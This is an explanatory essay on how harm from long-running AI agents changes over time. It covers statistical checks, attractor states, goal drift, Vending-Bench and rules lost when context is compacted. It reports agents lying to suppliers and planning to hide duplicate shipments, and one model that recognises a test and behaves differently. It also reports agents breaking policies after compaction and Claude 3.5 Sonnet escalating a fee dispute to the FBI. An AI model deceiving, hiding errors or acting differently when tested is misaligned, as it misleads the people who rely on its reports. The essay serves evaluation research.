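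The length of each stage also matters. A thousand copies that run for two weeks accumulate 38 years of operation, but none of them runs for longer than two weeks. If a fault usually appears after a month, the company will probably not see it during the trial and may then release the agent to everyone. It could instead keep the first group running and start the next group a month later. Faults would then probably appear in the older agents first, and the company would have a month to respond before they reached the newer ones. The company loses this warning when it replaces the model, because no older group has been running the new one, and the first users bear the start-up risk again.

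## Whether agents forget how they started

Suppose two copies of an agent take over identical shops, one with careful notes from the previous manager and the other with careless ones. If both copies make the same mistakes equally often after a month, the agent has forgotten how it started, meaning the probabilities of its actions no longer depend on its starting condition. One long run can then represent all the others. If the copies still differ, a long run represents only one kind of start, and the evaluator has to test many kinds.

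The four views depend in different ways on whether agents forget how they started. Discarding start-up data makes sense only if agents forget their start well within the test. The case for counting the start-up phase gets stronger the longer that phase lasts. Even a staged release can mislead if the first ten customers all start their agents the same way and later customers start theirs differently.

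AgingBench measures whether agents forget facts, which is different from whether their early choices stop affecting their behavior. An agent may lose every note from its first week and still buy from the supplier it chose that week.

### Two habits

An agent's behavior can look stable long before it stops depending on how the agent started. Suppose an agent switches between a careful mode, in which it checks each order against the stock, and a careless mode, in which it skips the check. It leaves either mode at a rate of 0.001 per hour, so each stretch in a mode lasts 1,000 hours on average, and in the long run the agent spends half its time in each.

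Let p(t) be the probability that the agent is careful at hour t. Then

dp/dt = 0.001(1 − p) − 0.001p,

where the first term is the flow from careless to careful and the second is the flow back. The solution is

p(t) = 1/2 + (p(0) − 1/2)e^(−t/500).

An agent that starts careful has p(0) = 1 and one that starts careless has p(0) = 0, so the difference between their values of p at hour t is e^(−t/500). The relaxation time is 500 hours, half the average length of a habit, because switches in both directions reduce the difference.

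| Running time | Initial difference that remains | Runs that have never switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 98% |
| 15 days | 49% | 70% |
| 30 days | 24% | 49% |
| 60 days | 6% | 24% |
| 96 days | 1% | 10% |

After 15 days, or 360 hours, about half of the initial difference remains, yet 70% of runs have shown only one habit and look steady. Suppose the agent makes 0.1 errors an hour when careful and 0.5 when careless. A run with no switch will have about 36 errors or about 180, while at the long-run rate, it would have 108. Nothing in such a run would make an evaluator suspect a second habit. The evaluator would also have very few switches from which to estimate the switching rate.

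*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the effect of the starting state fades much faster. A process has two states and a 30% chance of switching at each step. If it starts in the first state, the probabilities of being in the first and second states are 70% and 30% after one step, and 58% and 42% after two. The gap between them shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step, and this factor is the second eigenvalue of the transition table. For the agent with two habits, the factor is about 0.998 per hour.

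The survey also states the general theorem that a Markov chain with finitely many states has exactly one steady state, and converges to it from any start, if it can get from every state to every other and does not move in a fixed cycle. The starting state of such a chain eventually stops affecting its behavior, but an operator needs to know whether that happens within the deployment horizon. If an agent has two habits and no way to get from one to the other, its starting state will always affect its behavior.

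*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fits a two-state chain to real conversations with language models, where the state is whether a particular behavior is present or absent in a turn. If the previous turn made no difference, the probabilities of staying in each state would add up to 1. For the open models in the study, the average sum was generally above 1, which suggests that behavior carries over from turn to turn.

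In any two-state chain, the second eigenvalue is the sum of the probabilities of staying in each state, minus 1. If those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.7, the initial difference would halve each turn, leaving about 3% after five turns. But the sum can exceed 1 even if earlier turns have no effect. For example, if one topic provokes the behavior in every turn and another never does, counts that combine the two topics will appear to show carryover.

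### Comparing runs with R-hat

Statisticians who use Markov chain Monte Carlo have the same problem, because a run can stay in one region so long that it seems to have settled. In 1992 Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed the check now known as R-hat. The analyst starts several runs from very different conditions and compares the variation between runs with the variation within them. If the starting conditions no longer affect the runs and the runs are long enough, their averages should be nearly equal.

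For m runs of n observations each, let W be the average variance within a run and V the variance of the m run averages. Then

R-hat = √{[(n − 1)W/n + V]/W}.

When the averages agree, V is small and R-hat is close to 1. Analysts traditionally accepted R-hat values below 1.1, and many now want values below 1.01.

For example, suppose an evaluator runs four copies of an agent for 15 days and counts errors each day. The daily counts have a variance of 4 within each run. Two copies start with careful notes and average 2.0 and 2.2 errors a day, while the two that start with careless notes average 5.8 and 6.0. The variance of these four averages, V, is 4.83 and R-hat is 1.46, so a single run can't represent all four.

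Now suppose all four copies start with careful notes and average 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 errors a day. R-hat is 0.97, which looks excellent, but the agent depends on its notes as much as before. R-hat can show a difference between starts only if the evaluator tries starts that differ in the relevant way.

For an agent, these starts might include an empty memory, a memory from a deployment that went well, a memory from one that went badly, and a large backlog of unanswered mail. The evaluator needs at least two runs from each start, because a high R-hat doesn't prove that the starts caused the difference. If four copies of the agent with two habits all start careful and one switches early, their averages will differ by chance. Analysts also often cut each run in half and treat the halves as separate runs, which can reveal a trend that all the runs share.

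Rare harms are a problem for this method too. If no run contains a harm, W and V are both zero and R-hat is undefined. The evaluator could count something more frequent, such as purchases without the required approval, but would have to show that it predicts harm. Applying R-hat to agents is also only an analogy with Markov chain Monte Carlo, where runs usually take little computing time. Eight 15-day runs of an agent add up to 120 days of operation.

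### Language models as Markov chains

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text in its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes the model a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit in the window. Once the window fills and the prompt drops out, the prompt can affect the model only through what the model wrote while the prompt was still in the window.

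Zekri and colleagues proved that this chain has a single steady state, which does not depend on the prompt. They also gave a limit on how much of the prompt's influence can remain after n tokens:

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here K is the length of the window, and ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of text the model has written. The number ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window of text to any other in K steps.

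This limit is too loose to be useful for a real model. Zekri and colleagues' figures give GPT-3 more than 10^9,600 possible full context windows. The probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so the least likely one must have a probability below 10^−9,600. The formula therefore allows nearly all of the prompt's influence to last longer than anyone could run the model. Actual forgetting may be much faster, because the formula covers the worst case.

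A toy model trained with two symbols and a window of three forgot its start at a speed that depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. The model reached its steady state after 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. So an operator could change how long a model's start affects its output without changing the model's weights.

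The proof applies to a model that writes alone, not to an agent, which can save its original instructions in a file and reread them after they leave the context window.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured how newer models move from one word to the next in a word game. They numbered the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, gave each model a word whose letters add up to 100, and asked for another such word. In 20,000 attempts each, GPT-5 nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5. If a model keeps returning to the same five words, its current word soon gives no indication of the word it started from.

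Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck alternating between "attitude" and "discipline." A process that alternates perfectly has a stable average, but the word at any later step, even step 1,000, still depends on which of the two came first. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar cycles when models repeatedly paraphrased a text. In that case, the subject of the original text could also persist, because a faithful paraphrase preserves it.

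### Chains of retelling

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, directly measured how much of a starting text remains after repeated revision. A model received a text written by a person and produced a new version, which went to a fresh copy of the model, and so on for 50 steps. They ran each combination of 20 starting texts, six models and three tasks five times. After every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

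They then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s is the share of an initial difference in difficulty that remains after 50 retellings. If s is 0.3, two texts that start ten years of schooling apart in difficulty will end about three years apart on average. If the same rule applies to each further set of 50 retellings, each text's difficulty approaches I/(1 − s), regardless of where it started.

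The starting text had less influence when models had more freedom. Slopes were lowest when the task was to continue the text, higher when it was to take inspiration from it, and highest when it was to rephrase it without changing the meaning. Toxicity depended less on the starting text than the other properties did. By analogy, an agent that chooses its own projects might forget its start sooner than one that follows a fixed plan, but retold stories alone are not enough evidence for that.

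A straight line can also fail to show separate end states. With two Llama 3 models, the positivity scores gathered around two values instead of one, much like the agent with two habits. These models are old, so the slopes are mainly of historical interest, but an evaluator could use the same method on current agents by starting runs in a range of ways and measuring each run at its beginning and end.

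### Models talking to themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other without a task, their conversations often end in a recurring theme. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic tested in 2025. The magazine Nautilus quotes Anthropic's finding that the two copies quickly turned to philosophical questions about consciousness or their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations. They later moved to profuse gratitude and spiritual or poetic themes.

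Anthropic's researchers called this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process approaches from many different starting points. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kyle Fish of Anthropic about these experiments, it appeared even when the conversation began with hostility. This is evidence of forgetting, because conversations that started differently reached the same state.

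Other models end up on different topics. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, which covers 30-turn conversations, reports that copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start engineering projects together. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarizes tests with 200 conversations per model, reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 35% of Claude Opus 4's conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most common topic was "performativity," at about 46%. The 35% figure for Opus 4 is much lower than 90%, perhaps because it counts only the main topic of each conversation.

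*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reports 60-message conversations for seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it. The final messages clustered by model, with some overlap. Every conversation began with "Hello!" and the same open-ended instructions, so the clusters show that the models differ, but not that they forget how they started.

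Ko and Geiping (2026) varied the start in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The debates began close together and ended in regions typical of each model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and these ended in similar regions.

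Two parts of Ko and Geiping's analysis call for caution. First, they subtracted the average for each topic before comparing the replies. This removes much of what a conversation would retain from its starting topic, so the result concerns a model's style more than its subject. Second, their separation score divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the model's own spread. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1 because the squared distance already includes the model's own spread. The plots and the repeated debates are better evidence.

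Ko and Geiping also paired different models. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. So even if a model forgets its opening topic, its partner can still affect where it ends up.

*Mapping LLM attractor states*, a study of DeepSeek-V3, found that conversations fell into five clusters and that their content depended considerably on the opening conversation given as input. About a fifth of these inputs were close to pornographic, and they produced a cluster of their own. A model can therefore have several end states, and which one it reaches can depend on how it started.

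Earlier conversation can also change behavior that matters for safety. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked models hazardous questions with the finished conversations placed before them. All five models with room for improvement answered safely more often than without the conversations, although GPT-4.1 nano barely improved. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual theme may not be the cause. The experiment shows that a model's safety test results can differ between a fresh start and the end of a long conversation, but it did not measure how long the effect lasts.

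### Context equilibria

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions levels off, though people often assume that it grows with every turn. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. They measured the difference, D, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

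In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user made increasingly contrary requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. This lasted eight turns. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Dongre and colleagues found that D fluctuated around a limited level in both. To estimate that level in the rewriting task, they fitted

change in D = a + bD + noise.

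If b is negative, D tends to move toward −a/b, called the equilibrium, where its average change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4.

Reminders of the original goal generally helped. In the customer task, they lowered the average divergence of the three models by 6 to 12%. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

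The fitted equation also predicts how quickly a difference between starts should fade, because each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, b was −1.05, so only about 5% of a difference would remain after one turn. The equation doesn't describe Llama 3.1 8B with reminders well. There, b was −2.44, which makes the multiplier −1.44, so D should overshoot equilibrium by more each turn and never settle.

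Eight turns give only seven turn-to-turn changes, and in such a short series even a quantity that wanders without limit often produces a negative b. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that drift need not grow quickly, but weak evidence of a lasting equilibrium. It also doesn't compare different starts, so two runs could level off at different values without contradicting its results.

### Emergence World

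In these studies of retelling, conversation and drift, a model had no memory beyond the text in front of it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied agents with lasting memory. The agents had a record of events, diaries they wrote and reread, and notes on their relationships with other agents. They lived in a simulated town with more than 40 places and over 120 tools, and had to maintain their energy to survive. They could pass rules at the town hall with 70% of the vote.

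Akkil and colleagues compared five of these worlds, each with ten agents, over 15 days. The agents had the same roles, rules, resources and empty memories in every world, and only the models differed. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The crime counts include successful assaults, thefts and arson, all of which the rules prohibited.

| World | Survivors | Crimes over time | Government |
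|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose almost steadily for 15 days | Moderate activity |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then leveled off | Most votes, often divided |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until all agents died within four days | Little activity |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | No votes |

The worlds' crime counts diverged within the first week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early observations might predict the long-run outcome, but they noticed the pattern afterwards and did not test it as a forecast. The mixed world's outcome would have been hard to predict because its early crime rate did not last. Akkil and colleagues suggest that its agents may have learned restraint, but the rate may also have fallen because seven of the ten agents died, leaving fewer to commit crimes.

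These results are evidence that the choice of model can matter enormously over 15 days. They provide almost no evidence about whether agents forget their starts, because all five worlds started the same way. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found similar overall outcomes, so luck probably doesn't explain the main differences. But even an agent that never forgets its start would behave consistently if every run started identically. An R-hat calculated from those repeats would have the same weakness as the one from four copies with careful notes.

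The mixed world is limited evidence about starting conditions, because its agents began with different companions. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models. However, the companions stayed after the start, so the difference could come from the agents' current surroundings rather than memory of the first day. The 4.6% also comes from a world that lasted less than four days, so it is hard to separate the effect of company from the effect of running time.

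The study is also limited because Akkil and colleagues report detailed figures for only one representative run per world and used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The results also depend on what they counted. Claude's world had no crimes, but its agents were responsible for 18 confirmed deceptions, more than in any other world. Most involved begging for credits while claiming to have none. Two runs can agree on one kind of harm and differ on another, so an evaluator would need to calculate R-hat separately for each kind.

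The same platform could test forgetting directly. An evaluator could run eight worlds with the same model, four in which the agents start with empty memories and four in which they remember a week of thefts. If the two groups had the same crime rate at the end, that would be good evidence that the agents had forgotten those two starts. If the rates still differed, the agents would not have forgotten their start, but 15 days might be too short to show that the difference is permanent. Agents with the two habits described earlier would retain about half of their initial difference after 15 days and only 6% after 60 days.

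## Whether harm becomes rarer or more common as an agent runs

An agent that has run for ten hours without doing harm may be past the mistakes agents make early in a run, or it may not have run long enough to lose track of its instructions. The operator can relax a little in the first case but should start watching more closely in the second.

### Falling, constant and rising rates

The Weibull curve, which Hamilton fitted to agents' success on tasks of different lengths, can describe both cases. Applied by analogy to running time, it gives the probability that a run has caused no harm by hour t as

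S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The hourly hazard rate for a run's first harm is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1).

These three agents are equally likely to pass a 10-hour test:

| | Falling (k = 0.5) | Constant (k = 1) | Rising (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate at hour 1 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Hazard rate at hour 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Hazard rate at hour 100 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
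| Runs with no harm by hour 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Runs with no harm by hour 100 | 73% | 37% | 4% |

An evaluator who sees 90% of tests pass and assumes a constant rate will predict that 37% of runs reach hour 100 without harm. This prediction is half the true figure for the agent that improves and about nine times the true figure for the agent that gets worse.

The timing of harms within the test is some evidence of whether the rate of harm is falling, constant or rising. Among failed runs, half of the first harms occur within about 2.4 hours for the improving agent, 4.9 for the constant one and 6.2 for the worsening one. But an estimate of k from n harms has a typical error of about k/√n, so an evaluator needs about 16 harms to tell a constant rate from the other two with reasonable confidence. At these rates, that takes about 170 tests.

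A Weibull rate also moves in only one direction, so it can't describe a bathtub curve or a backlog of wrong orders that grows before it shrinks. When k is below 1, the rate falls toward zero, whereas the settling agent's rate levels off at 0.002 harms an hour.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents drift away from an assigned goal. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal, such as keeping the fund's carbon emissions low. They then showed the agents news articles and emails that favored pursuing profit instead. The drift score measures how much smaller a share of the budget the agent spent in line with its goal than it did in an undisturbed run. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2.

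After 30 quarters of trading, agents given a plain statement of their goal had drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. More forceful instructions reduced the scores considerably. In a harder experiment, the agents first pursued profit for up to 64 quarters as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. All of them drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, mostly by failing to sell shares they already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs.

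The length of the text was probably not the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift was usually much lower. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these replies, as if the agent were copying its earlier behavior. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

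Newer models drifted much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted. But when the newer models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters.

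Some of this drift came from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after Menon and colleagues explicitly told it to reinvest money already invested in shares. Results in a simulated emergency room also differed from those at the fund.

For these newer models, a bad history had a large effect, while running time alone had little effect over 30 steps. If the same is true of harm, the risk could stay low until a first mistake enters the agent's history and then rise sharply. A test that stops each run at the first harm would miss that rise.

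*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, based on simulated workflows. It does not measure a rate of decline for any real agent. The simulation modeled how agents might behave, and its parameters determined which answers counted as correct. The comparison is also between workflows that had scored well on a stability index and workflows that had already scored badly.

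### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. They could see the last 30,000 tokens of their history and keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Every model stopped selling before the end of its runs, on average. Backlund and Petersson compared the day when sales stopped with the day when the agent's memory was full:

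| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation is only 0.17, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence that full memories do not explain the failures. However, among the eight models other than Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not prove that a full memory causes failure, because a model that does more each day will both fill its memory and run into trouble in fewer days. Two other results support their conclusion better. The two best models kept selling for more than a month after their memories were full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

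Most failures began with a small misunderstanding. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain day, try to stock the machine that morning and get an error because the goods had not yet arrived. A person would have waited a few hours, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of not delivering and repeatedly threatened legal action, eventually cutting the notice it gave from 30 days to one second.

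This misunderstanding could occur at the first delivery, so some of the risk came early. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days and the fifth did well, so its average of 15 days describes neither outcome. But once an agent had gone wrong, its behavior often got worse with time, and it rarely recovered. The chance of a first failure can therefore fall during a run while the severity of what follows a failure rises.

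The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and better tools for notes and reminders. The top models now use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline, but they still earn far less than they could. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, while Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy.

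An agent can earn steadily and still behave badly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up prices on day 6 of one run and day 200 of another, and Grok 4.7 did so on day 303. These examples show that the lies aren't only a start-up problem, but they don't show how often the models lied. Calculating a rate would require dividing the number of lies in each month by the number of emails in which the agent could have lied. Grok 4.7 also wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, and a note like that could lead an agent to repeat a single bad decision for the rest of the run.

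Some models also recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were part of the test, and placed only small orders. Its behavior over a year in the test may be a poor guide to its behavior over a year in a real shop, where it might be less suspicious.

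### Rules lost when software shortens the context

The best evidence that harm becomes more common as an agent runs concerns compaction, in which the software around a model replaces older text with a shorter version, often a summary. *Slipstream* (2026) calls compaction the dominant approach for long tasks and says that agent systems usually do it well before the context window is full. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that whoever writes a summary has to predict what the agent will need later. A rule that has not mattered for hours may look unimportant.

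*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when such a rule disappears. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request for something the rule forbade. Seven models each did nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 sessions in all.

While the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when nobody had stated a rule. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. In a subset of sessions with compaction, including some in which an attacker tried to remove the rule, the models broke it in 38% of cases when it was missing from the summary and in none when it was included.

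Chen also separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of text length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it could see it in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero. GLM-5.1 did well with its own summaries because of how it wrote them. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule 53% of the time.

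After compaction, violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of basic safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6, because models often refuse such requests even without a rule. In a separate test, violations did not rise when the policy was in the system message, which the software preserved. Adding the rule back after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, prevented every violation in the main experiment.

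*The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that agents lost control in 87% of trials when a shortened context left out the limits on what they could do, and in none when it kept them. The tasks came from four areas chosen because they readily produced failures, so 87% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

Compacting an agent's memory more times does more damage. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 by having it repeatedly compress text, with instructions to keep the safety rules. The model kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five, so it lost an average of about a third of the remaining rules in each round after the first.

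Combining this with Chen's 38% gives a rough idea of how the risk changes during a run, though the two studies used different set-ups. The chance that an agent obeys a forbidden request would be zero before the first compaction, about 18% after it and 34% after the fifth. It could never exceed 38%, because an agent can lose a rule only once. The rate would therefore rise in steps and then level off, which no Weibull curve does.

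A test that ends before the first compaction would find none of this harm. The evaluator could give the agent a smaller context window, so that compactions come sooner, or read the summaries to check whether the rules are still there. Reading the summaries takes less work than waiting for violations, but it detects only this one cause. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and AgingBench reports a similar result for facts. Both findings suggest that the problem also occurs outside such experiments.

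### Learning, corrections and Project Vend

Agents can also get better at a job with practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this. Each model controls a simulated robot, practices a task five times, and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then does the task in ten scenes with new rooms and lighting. To measure how much start-up harm the practice removes, an evaluator could compare how many objects the robot breaks during practice and afterwards.

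However, agents don't necessarily improve as they run. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and found that experience from earlier work helped the models with some later decisions and misled them on others.

Corrections from users should also lower the rate of harm, if the agent remembers them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent Claudius ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the shop's customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A tester who stopped watching on the day of the announcement would have wrongly concluded that the correction had lasted.

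The shop also provides one of the few dated records of an agent going wrong in real use. On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's address from The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after wrongly concluding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how Claudius recovered. One temporary episode can't establish whether such episodes become more common as an agent runs.

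Other problems started at once, because Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused their requests for dangerous materials but gave in to many requests for discounts. An early peak in such problems depends as much on the customers' curiosity as on the agent's inexperience.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in the shop's second phase. This may not mean that Claudius made fewer costly mistakes simply because it had been running longer, since Anthropic had also replaced the model twice, given it better tools and changed its instructions. Customers had also grown tired of pressing it for deals, so Anthropic invited reporters from The Wall Street Journal to put it under pressure again.

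The trend also depended on what was counted. After Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A record of discounts alone would have shown a large improvement while the shop was giving money away through refunds and credits.

### Whether supervision loosens

The amount of harm can change even if the agent does not, because people check its work differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how users oversee Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

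So supervision changed form, but it is unclear whether it became weaker overall. Suppose that users who review each action before it runs stop 80% of the harmful ones, and that nobody stops any in sessions without this review. If unreviewed sessions rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 36% to 52%, so the same agent would cause 44% more harm. But if experienced users could stop 40% of the harmful actions in unreviewed sessions by interrupting, the increase would disappear. Anthropic's figures don't show whether they do, since users interrupt for many reasons, such as the agent being slow.

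Some of the change may also come from which users remain in the data. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from their first week than people who soon stopped using it. The data also count a user's sessions rather than the agent's running time, and most turns last less than a minute, so they are only indirect evidence about a shopkeeping agent that runs for months under the same manager.

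Longer use also increases exposure to harm. In a later study, Anthropic put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. If someone doubles their hours and the hourly rate of harm stays constant, they should expect twice as many harms a week.

### When the average falls but no agent improves

In the earlier example of high-risk and low-risk deployments, the average hazard rate fell although no agent became safer. With 1,000 runs that stop at their first harm, half with a hazard rate of 0.1 an hour and half with 0.01, the same effect appears within hours:

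| Hour | Runs still going | Riskier runs among them | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.055 |
| 5 | 779 | 39% | 0.045 |
| 10 | 636 | 29% | 0.036 |
| 24 | 439 | 10% | 0.019 |
| 48 | 314 | 1% | 0.011 |

The size of the effect depends on how much the runs differ:

change in the average rate = average change within runs − variance of the rates among surviving runs.

At hour 0, the two rates are each 0.045 from their average, so the variance is 0.045², or about 0.002. If every agent's own rate rose by 0.001 an hour, the average would still begin to fall by 0.001 an hour, so an operator could see an improvement while every agent was becoming more dangerous.

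When it is safe, the evaluator can avoid this by letting runs continue after a harm and counting every harm. In the example, both groups would then stay at full size, and the average would remain at 0.055. If a harm has to end the run, the evaluator can compare runs with the same model, task and starting condition, which removes at least the known differences.

Selection can work in the other direction when agents stop because they have finished. Suppose half of the runs are easy tasks that take five hours and cause 0.01 harms an hour, and the other half are hard tasks that take 24 hours and cause 0.1 harms an hour. The average rate is 0.055 for the first five hours and 0.1 after that, because only the hard tasks are still running. Anyone studying coding agents has to check for this, since long sessions are probably harder than short ones from the start.

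In Vending-Bench, the average number of actions per day declined over the simulation. Backlund and Petersson attribute the decline for the two best models largely to runs ending, so their graphs of averages can't be taken to show how a typical agent behaved over time.

### Choosing a clock

An agent's harms per hour can fall while its harms per step stay constant. Suppose an agent causes one harm per 1,000 steps. It takes 60 steps an hour while it sets up a shop and 6 an hour once the shop is running. Its harms per hour fall from 0.06 to 0.006, but each step is as risky as before. If a busy holiday season brings it back to 60 steps an hour, its harms per hour will rise to 0.06 again.

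Simulated time makes comparison harder. Most of the original Vending-Bench runs took between five and ten real hours, even when they simulated months of business. In its longest run, o3-mini covered 222 simulated days with at most 2,000 messages, or about nine a day, which is probably far fewer than a real shopkeeper would need.

Context length counts only the tokens the model can still access, so an agent could process 10 million tokens without its context ever exceeding 30,000. Compaction shortens the context as the agent keeps running, so a graph of harm against context length could hide the effect of rules lost from the context.

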